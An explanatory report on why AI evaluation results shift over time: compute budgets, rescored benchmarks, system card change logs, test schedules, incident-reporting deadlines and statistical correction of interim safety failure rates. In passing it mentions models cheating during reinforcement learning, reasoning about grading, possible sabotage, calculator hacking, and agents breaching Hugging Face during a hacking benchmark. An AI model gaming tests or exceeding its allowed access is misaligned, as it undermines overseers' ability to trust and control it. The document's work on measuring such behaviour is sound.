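Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better scaffold or the older, smaller set of problems. The problem set probably wasn't the whole cause. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the newer set kept all the old problems and the December model had failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. On those assumptions, the change of problems explains at most about 10 points of the 15-point gap, and probably much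 less.

The model had changed too. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, reported that the released version was a different model and that all its computing settings were smaller than the one it had tested.

The difference in computing budget seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap. TechCrunch noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score for o3, which matched Epoch AI's result. If that score came from the same pre-release model with less computing, most of the drop would have appeared without any change of model. To measure how much the model, budget and problem set each contributed, someone would have to run both models at both budgets on both problem sets, but outsiders have never had access to the December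 model.

In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mostly uses that model's safety results as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same weights but spends extra computing in parallel on each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that this setting could change the risks. Separate tests are important for dangerous capabilities, because more computing can raise a score considerably even when the weights stay the same.

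### Results that change after publication

A system card can change after readers have started to quote it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and its change log lists six entries by the end of the month:

- On September 9, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had written after training ended. It also warned that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.
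- The same day, it revised its section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart that had caused confusion.
- On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the test with the wrong settings.
- Also on September 22, it added results for Astra on updated versions of some alignment tests, together with an appendix on two other models. Another appendix followed on September 29.

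The first change left the scores alone but affected how strong they are as evidence, since the developer can't have trained against a test that didn't exist yet. The HealthBench correction replaced the scores. The table now contains only the new ones, so readers can't tell from it how large the error was. Anyone who copied the figures before September 22 has the old scores under the same title.

OpenAI sometimes leaves a misleading score in place and adds a note. In the GPT-5.5 card, the share of acceptable replies to hateful prompts appears to fall from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A reader who saw only the table would see a decline that OpenAI doesn't consider real.

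The text around the figures can change as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had softened the wording of its AI self-improvement section on launch day. Anthropic clarified in the change log for the Claude Fable 5 card that certain concerns about the model's welfare applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

Other evidence is published in a separate document. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and, several days later, published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Later documents can also depend on earlier ones. In the Claude Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic refers to its August 2026 risk report for part of its reasoning. A developer that publishes in stages should therefore state the test date and model version for every result, and keep the old value next to each correction.

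### How old and recomputed scores create a false trend

For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI changed how it scores HealthBench. Long answers tend to earn more points because they have more chances to satisfy the graders' criteria, so OpenAI introduced a penalty for length:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (average length − 2,000) / 500

HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, has a length penalty of 1.47 points, with length measured in characters. GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 57.2 and an average length of 3,818 characters, which gives an adjusted score of 57.2 − 1.47 × 3.64, or about 51.8. OpenAI also updated its testing software and recomputed the scores of older models.

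A reader who takes GPT-5.4's raw score and GPT-5.5's adjusted score would see no progress at all:

| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 51.9 | 57.2 | +5.3 |
| Adjusted for length | 48.1 | 51.8 | +3.7 |
| Raw, then adjusted | 51.9 | 51.8 | −0.1 |

Even when two models are scored the same way, which one scores higher can depend on the scoring method. On the standard HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5.1 on raw scores but 5.9 points above it after adjustment for length, because GPT-5.1 wrote much longer answers. If a company switched from raw to adjusted scores between those two models without recomputing the older score, it would show a drop of 7.4 points, more than the drop in raw scores.

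#### The same name for a changed model

Recomputing an older model's scores can also cause trouble when that model has changed. In its system cards, OpenAI compares a new model with the latest version of each older one. Between the o1 card and the o3-mini card, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to prioritize the right instructions when messages conflict, and GPT-4o's scores rose as a result. The table shows the share of conflicts that each model resolved correctly.

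| Conflicting instructions | GPT-4o, December 2024 | GPT-4o, January 2025 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and user | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| System and developer | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| System and user | 68% | 78% | 73% |

o3-mini is ahead of GPT-4o on all three tests using the December figures, but level on one and behind on two using the January figures. Both comparisons are valid. The first shows whether o3-mini improved on the GPT-4o of December, and the second shows which model a customer should have chosen in January.

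OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers generally shouldn't compare its results with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and questions change. When a series has to cover several cards, a model that appears in more than one can be used to check whether their scores are comparable. GPT-5.5 has identical scores on all four versions of HealthBench in the April and September 2026 cards, and OpenAI used the same length penalties both times. It is therefore fairly safe to combine the scores and say that the adjusted Professional score rose from 48.1 for GPT-5.4 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. However, if OpenAI copied GPT-5.5's scores instead of running the test again, the match can't be used to rule out a change in the test software.

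If the shared model's scores differ, a team should rerun the older models. Subtracting the difference from every score works only if the new method changes all models' scores by the same amount, and the length penalty affects some models more than others.

### How test schedules leave gaps

A published result also depends on when the developer's rules call for a test. Early safety policies mostly tied tests to "effective" computing power, which counts improvements in training methods as well as the computing power itself.

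| Earlier policy | Growth in computing power that required tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (as an aim) | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of post-training progress |

If a policy requires a test each time training compute grows by a factor of k, a run can end just before the next test is due, leaving up to 1 − 1/k of its compute after the last required test. That is half the run when k is 2, three quarters when k is 4 and five sixths when k is 6. Learning-rate decay also raises capability scores during this untested stretch. A compute trigger can also miss increases in danger that come from a new tool or a larger compute budget for each answer, since these require hardly any additional training.

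Companies now rely more on elapsed time and stages of development to schedule safety assessments. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule catches gradual changes that no release would reveal, but it can miss fast ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a company that tested every six months could skip a model. A report's cut-off date adds to the delay. If the data ended on July 15 and the next report came out in February, readers would rely on the old data for about seven months.

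OpenAI places its main checks between stages. It requires alignment tests before its own staff can use Astra-class models, and then an initial period of restricted use. The test results can therefore still change the decision to give more people access. But this schedule doesn't guarantee a test during a long stage, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat within a few hundred steps.

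The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, combines all three approaches. It asks developers to run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. It also asks them to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. Combining the approaches seems right because each trigger covers changes the others miss, but a developer can still leave a gap by choosing its trigger points badly.

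#### The case for outside tests during training

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, which was enough time to find a fault and see it corrected. The argument in 2026 for giving evaluators access during training is that some harm happens earlier. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. Testing in the last weeks before a public release is too late to prevent such an incident. Evaluators who had followed a training run could also tell whether a failure had disappeared gradually or just before the final test.

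Each additional person with access to a checkpoint makes theft easier, and OpenAI now encrypts its Astra checkpoints. Mid-training results also go out of date quickly, so the evaluators would have to return several times. OpenAI's agreement with METR and three other assessors, which can include access to checkpoints, may show whether companies can manage these problems.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report

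In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had also received internal data for a separate assessment of October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

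The two documents differ partly because the August report's cut-off fell about three months before the period that METR assessed. If progress accelerated in between, a correct July estimate would be too low for October. A judgement that the August report understated the acceleration at the time must therefore rest on its evidence or method, not on events after the cut-off.

To separate the effect of the difference in method from the effect of time, someone would have to apply METR's October method to the July data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reports a speed-up of 1.3 times in July, and that an evaluator's method gives 1.6 for the same data and 2.0 for October. The difference in method then accounts for 0.3 of the increase and the passage of time for 0.4. Outsiders can't make this calculation for Anthropic, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most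 informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or only expected, so Anthropic could accept the consequences without agreeing that current models had already caused a speed-up of that size. This makes the dispute less urgent for the company's safeguards, but it still matters to anyone who uses the August report as the starting point of a trend.

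### Incident reports at different stages

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines that account for the difference between early and final information. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. The deadline for an initial report is counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

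| Serious incident under the EU code | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, the developer sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

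The American state laws mainly cover the first report. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but doesn't have to. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report.

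Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its model helped cause a serious, irreversible disruption of a power network, and the parties resolve the incident on May 10. Under the EU code, the initial report is due by March 3. If the developer files it that day, intermediate reports are due by March 31 and April 28, and the final report by July 9. If the incident also counts under California's law, the developer must report it there by March 16 and may not have to file anything further. A count of documents would show four in Europe and one in California for the same event.

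Counts of one kind of document aren't comparable either if they come from different stages of investigation. An initial report may be little more than a suspicion. Later work can show that the model wasn't responsible, that two reports describe the same event or that the harm was worse than it first appeared. In an invented example, developers file 40 initial reports in the first quarter, and investigations eventually confirm 24 incidents. In the second quarter they file 30 initial reports, and most of the investigations are still open. Comparing the 24 confirmed incidents with the 30 new reports gives a rise of 25%, although initial reports fell by 25%.

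A regulator can avoid this by giving each incident one identifier, recording the date it happened and comparing quarters at the same stage. If it needs figures for the latest quarter before the investigations end, it can use a nowcast to estimate how many incidents will be confirmed, provided the share of reports it eventually confirms has stayed stable. Comparisons between Europe and the US states also require a common definition. Under California's law, for instance, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

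## How can a team learn how far its interim figures usually miss?

A team can keep every interim figure it reports and compare each one with the final result. If its early failure rates have usually been about a percentage point too low, the next one probably is too. Statistical agencies have studied their estimates of economic growth this way for decades. AI developers can use the same method, although they have far fewer past figures to learn from.

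### How agencies track their own estimates

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after each quarter ends, followed by second and third estimates at monthly intervals. It then adds fuller data in annual updates, and about every five years it also revises its definitions and methods.

A vintage is a figure as it stood on a given date, and a revision is the later vintage minus the earlier one. The advance estimate of annualised GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, a revision of +0.9 points. Keeping every vintage matters because a later revision can reverse an earlier one. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered that quarter's growth from 2.0% to 1.6%, and BEA's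 third estimate (2026) raised it to 2.1%.

Two averages summarise a set of revisions:

mean revision = sum of the revisions / number of revisions

mean absolute revision = sum of their sizes, ignoring the signs / number of revisions

The mean revision shows whether early figures tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision shows how far off they typically are. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) reports both for 1999 to 2022, comparing early estimates of growth with the latest ones. The table gives the results for annualised growth after inflation, in percentage points.

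| Estimate | Months after the quarter | Mean revision | Mean absolute revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
| Second | 2 | −0.08 | 1.18 |
| Third | 3 | −0.17 | 1.19 |

The advance estimates were right on average but typically missed by 1.2 points. Estimates made two months later were hardly closer, so a team thinking of delaying a report should check whether later versions of its own figures have been more accurate.

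A mean revision of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. On average, BEA's advance figures were 3.04 points too low for business investment in structures, such as factories, and 0.17 points too high for consumer spending. A developer should therefore study the revisions to each safety test's score as well as those to the overall score.

Nobody observes an economy's true growth, so Fixler and colleagues take small revisions as a sign that an estimate is reliable, which is a weaker claim than saying it is accurate. AI test results can also be reliable in this sense without being accurate. If a grader overlooks one kind of sabotage in both the interim and the final test, the revisions may be tiny even though both figures are too low.

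### Correcting a seventh figure with six past ones

In an invented example, a developer has interim and final failure rates for six released models.

| Model | Interim rate | Final rate | Revision in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 |
| B | 4.0% | 6.0% | +2.0 |
| C | 2.5% | 2.9% | +0.4 |
| D | 5.0% | 4.6% | −0.4 |
| E | 3.5% | 5.3% | +1.8 |
| F | 6.0% | 7.6% | +1.6 |

The revisions add up to 6.0 points, so the mean revision is +1.0. If we ignore the minus sign for model D, they add up to 6.8 points, so the mean absolute revision is 1.13. A seventh model has an interim rate of 4.5%, and adding the mean revision gives a corrected rate of 5.5%.

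The revisions have a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If they are roughly normal and the new model resembles the old ones, a 95% range for its final rate is

corrected rate ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past models and t allows for how few there are. With six models, t is 2.57 and the range extends 2.6 points each way, from 2.9% to 8.1%. The developer still can't tell whether the final rate will be lower than the interim one or nearly twice as high.

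If the team corrects each of the six models using the average revision of the other five, the typical miss falls only from 1.13 points to 0.96. With 20 past models and the same scatter, the range would narrow slightly, to 2.0 points each way, and no amount of history would bring it below about 1.9. To do better, the team has to improve the interim figures themselves, for example by starting the slowest tasks first so that fewer results are late.

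### Does the error grow with the figure?

Adding one point assumes that every interim rate is too low by the same amount. A regression can test this assumption by fitting a line through the past pairs:

final = a + b × interim + error

Economists usually trace this test to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. rOpenSci's *Revision Patterns and Statistics* explains that the test checks whether a = 0 and b = 1, which would mean that interim figures need no correction at any level. If a is 1 and b is 1, interim figures are always about one point too low. If a third of all failures are still unreported on the interim date, the final rate will be 1.5 times the interim rate, so a will be 0 and b will be 1.5.

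For the six models, the best fit is a = 0.67 and b = 1.08, but the 95% interval for b runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the developer can't tell whether to add one point or multiply by 1.25, the ratio of the average final rate to the average interim one. The choice hardly matters for an interim rate of 4.5%, which the two corrections raise to 5.5% and 5.6%. For a rate of 12%, twice the highest in the table, they give 13% and 15%. The developer also can't reject a = 0 and b = 1, but with so few models that is weak evidence that no correction is needed.

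#### New information or measurement error

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two reasons for revisions. If an early figure already makes the best use of everything known at the time, only new information ("news") can change it. Revisions are then unrelated to the early figures, and the final figures vary more than the early ones. If an early figure is instead the final figure plus a measurement error ("noise"), later data remove the error. Unusually high early figures then tend to be revised down, and the early figures vary more than the final ones.

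With pure noise, b is below 1:

b = variance of final rates / (variance of final rates + variance of the error)

Suppose final rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across models, and a small test adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then b is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. A model whose interim rate is 3 points above the usual level will, on average, finish about 2.1 points above it.

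A team can reduce noise immediately by running more test questions. To reduce revisions caused by news, it has to wait or get the information sooner. Britain's statistics office is trying to get it sooner. Tax records could show firms' spending on materials and services nearly two years before the annual surveys do, according to *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy* (Walton and Dey-Chowdhury, 2026).

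Mankiw and Shapiro tested US output figures from 1975 to 1982. Later estimates varied more than early ones, and neither the early figures nor interest rates or share prices predicted the revisions. The revisions were therefore better described as new information than as corrections of measurement error, though Mankiw and Shapiro caution that their sample was small. Even with good use of the available data, the early figures were imprecise. When the preliminary estimate showed no growth, the 80% range for the final one ran from −2.8% to +2.8%.

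In the invented table, the revisions have a correlation of 0.11 with the interim rates and 0.65 with the final ones. This is weak evidence of news, because with only six models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.65 would arise by chance about one time in six. The average revision of one point doesn't fit either pure case, since both assume that early figures are right on average. Testing an unfinished model can produce this kind of steady bias.

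### Models that never get a final result

The table includes only models that were released. An abandoned model usually has an interim figure but no final one, so the average excludes it. Deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model, has the same gap, because Williams and colleagues can compare a forecast with real use only if the company releases the model.

Suppose the developer in the example also abandoned three models when late results began to look bad, and those models' failure rates would have risen by 3, 4 and 5 points. The mean revision across all nine models would be 2.0 points, twice the mean for the released models, and the new model's corrected failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 5.5%.

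The average revision among released models can also be too high for an unscreened model. This happens if the developer abandons models only because their interim rates are high, and those rates are partly bad luck, since many of the missing revisions would have been downward. The regression works better under this rule because it compares models with similar interim rates, but it has no data above the cut-off. When the developer also acts on later results, as in the example, the regression is biased too.

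The simplest remedy is to finish grading the tasks an abandoned checkpoint has already attempted. This shows how much late results would have changed the checkpoint's rate, but not how a finished model would have behaved. A decay branch can stand in for the end of pre-training, but no similar shortcut exists for skipped post-training. The developer should at least list its abandoned models, with their interim figures and why it stopped each one.

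### When past revisions stop being a guide

Britain's statistics office, the ONS, publishes tables showing how its GDP estimate for each quarter changed. In the 1990s, its first estimates of quarterly growth were too low by an average of 0.1 percentage points, a statistically significant bias. In the 2000s the average revision was zero, so a correction based on the 1990s would have made the later estimates less accurate. rjdverse's *Revision analysis tool with JDemetra+ version 3.x algorithms*, the guide to a software package for studying revisions, warns of this risk.

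Revisions are also larger when conditions change quickly. Walton and Dey-Chowdhury report that since 2000 the mean absolute revision to UK growth has been 0.5 percentage points in recessions and recoveries and 0.2 at other times. Early estimates assume that the value firms add moves in line with their turnover. That assumption failed after the pandemic, when firms cut their use of materials and energy as prices rose, and the ONS later had to raise its growth figures for 2022.

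Several changes could break the pattern for an AI developer in the same way:

- A new grader may catch failures that the old one missed, which can alter the interim and final rates by different amounts.
- A new training method, such as much longer reinforcement learning, can leave the interim checkpoint further from the finished model.
- A new type of model may fail more slowly. Revisions from a chat model say little about an agent that works for two days.
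- A new release process can even reverse the sign. If the developer adds a round of safety training after the interim test, failure rates may start to fall before release.

After any of these changes, the team should start a new series and widen its ranges until it has new final results. Another developer's revisions are a poor substitute for the team's own. When the OECD compared revisions across countries, it found significant average revisions over the short term in Australia, Denmark, Indonesia and Ireland, but none in twelve others, including Germany and the United States.

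#### Freezing the measurement procedure

The developer can prevent one of these breaks by fixing the measurement procedure in advance. Williams and colleagues, for example, settled the prompt for each grader before making their forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz set a similar standard for economists, calling predictions "scientific" only if they came from an explicit method that others could reproduce and check.

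For an AI test, the frozen procedure should cover the grader model and its prompt, how the team draws tasks, the time and computing limits, the scaffold, the active safeguards and the rules for leaving out results. It should also cover the test software. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an older model, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that the 15-point gap came from different test software.

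If a grader has to change, the team should run both versions on the same stored outputs. Suppose the old grader gives an interim rate of 4.5%, the new one gives 5.4% on the same outputs, and the final rate under the new grader is 6.0%. Of the 1.5-point rise, 0.9 points come from the change of grader, and only the remaining 0.6 belong in the new series of revisions. Keeping a grader unchanged for comparison shouldn't stop a team from using a better one to look for danger.

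### What to record with an interim figure

To correct a figure later, a team needs to know exactly what the figure measured and what was missing. The table shows a completed record for the invented seventh model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Share of tasks with at least one action the user did not allow |
| Interim value | 4.5% (45 of 1,000 finished tasks) |
| Checkpoint | Reinforcement learning step 600, saved September 11, 2026 |
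| Safeguards | Approval prompts on, blocking monitor off |
| Observation window | Staff use, September 14 to October 11, 2026 |
| Data cut-off | October 16, 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| Results outstanding | 100 of 1,100 tasks: 40 still running, 60 awaiting review |
| Checkpoints tested | 4; the team chose this one by its score on a separate coding test |
| Grader | Version 3.2, frozen September 7; also used for models A to F |
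| Expected final rate | 5.5%, with a 95% range of 2.9% to 8.1% |
| Planned final test | Release candidate, four weeks of staff use, same grader, all results due by January 29, 2027 |
| If abandoned | Grade the 100 outstanding tasks and record the reason for stopping |

The entry on checkpoints lets a reader judge whether the winner's curse applies. It probably has little effect here, because the team didn't use the failure rate to choose the checkpoint. Setting the final test in advance keeps the team from later picking a window that makes the results look better, and the written forecast lets others check how well the correction worked.

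When more results arrive, the team should add a new vintage with its own cut-off date instead of overwriting the record. A table with one row per model and one column per vintage, as in rjdverse's guide, makes it easy to compare figures from the same stage.

#### What developers and evaluators publish now

A search found no developer or evaluator that publishes a complete record of this kind, though it did not cover every developer or all of the system cards from late 2026. The closest example is the GPT-5.4 study by Williams and colleagues, who publicly registered their forecasts, measurement window and scoring rule, and reported how each correction changed the results. In the comparison with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test, the p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts filed before release, 0.006 for the revised ones and 0.047 after corrections. A reader who saw only the revised forecasts'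 p-value would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. But the study covers forecasts from replayed conversations, so it does not record late results or the number of checkpoints tested.

Shared formats for test results could hold such records. *Every Eval Ever* describes a public collection covering more than 22,000 models. Contributors can't edit a record once it is accepted. Under the project's proposed rules, they would correct it by adding a new record and linking the two. The format has fields for the test software and dates, but no dedicated fields for a data cut-off, outstanding results or the number of checkpoints tested. Contributors could put these in free-form fields, but other users would have trouble comparing them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists the test date as an optional field and "unknown" as an acceptable software version.

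### Cost and delay

The team already has most of the entries, so filling in the record should take little time. Running an old grader alongside a new one takes more resources, as does testing models that will never generate revenue.

The larger problem is that final results accumulate slowly. At the 75-day pace of OpenAI's Astra releases, collecting six final results would take about 15 months, and the developer would probably change its training methods in the meantime.

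A team collects data faster if it tracks several behaviours per model. Williams and colleagues got 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from only three releases. But those pairs aren't 60 independent cases, because a fault in the replay software can affect many behaviours at once. How well a team can predict the error for a new release still depends mostly on how many releases it has tracked.

### When a bound is enough

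For some safety decisions, a team needs only the lowest and highest rates still possible given the outstanding tasks. In the record above, the checkpoint's rate on the full set will be between 4.1% (45 of 1,100) and 13.2% (145 of 1,100).

Suppose the developer's policy requires live monitoring when this rate exceeds 2% and an end to staff use when it exceeds 15%. The team can make both decisions on the day of the report, since the rate is certain to pass 2% and cannot reach 15%. If the limit for staff use were 10%, the bounds alone wouldn't be enough to decide. But the rate would reach 10% only if 65 of the 100 outstanding tasks failed, and fewer than one in 20 tasks have failed so far. The team could restrict use for a few days while reviewers check the outstanding tasks first.

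These bounds apply only to this checkpoint and these tasks. A decision about releasing the finished model has to use the wider evidence from past revisions, which gives a range of 2.9% to 8.1% that is probable but not guaranteed. If the release limit is 2%, the whole range is above it, and the developer can start work on a fix without waiting for the final test. If the limit is 5%, it falls inside the range, so the developer can't conclude from the interim figure that the model meets it.

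A team can also set an upper bound in advance on how often failures it hasn't thought of will occur. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, using a sample of about 700,000 real replies. They assumed their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A type that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there were ten such types, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

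The audit found no new type, so under these assumptions any that existed were probably rarer than about 3 in 100,000. The weakest assumption is that the audit catches anything that appears ten times. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in time, but calculator hacking was fairly common. A developer could test the assumption by planting ten examples of a rarer failure in the sample and counting how many the audit finds.
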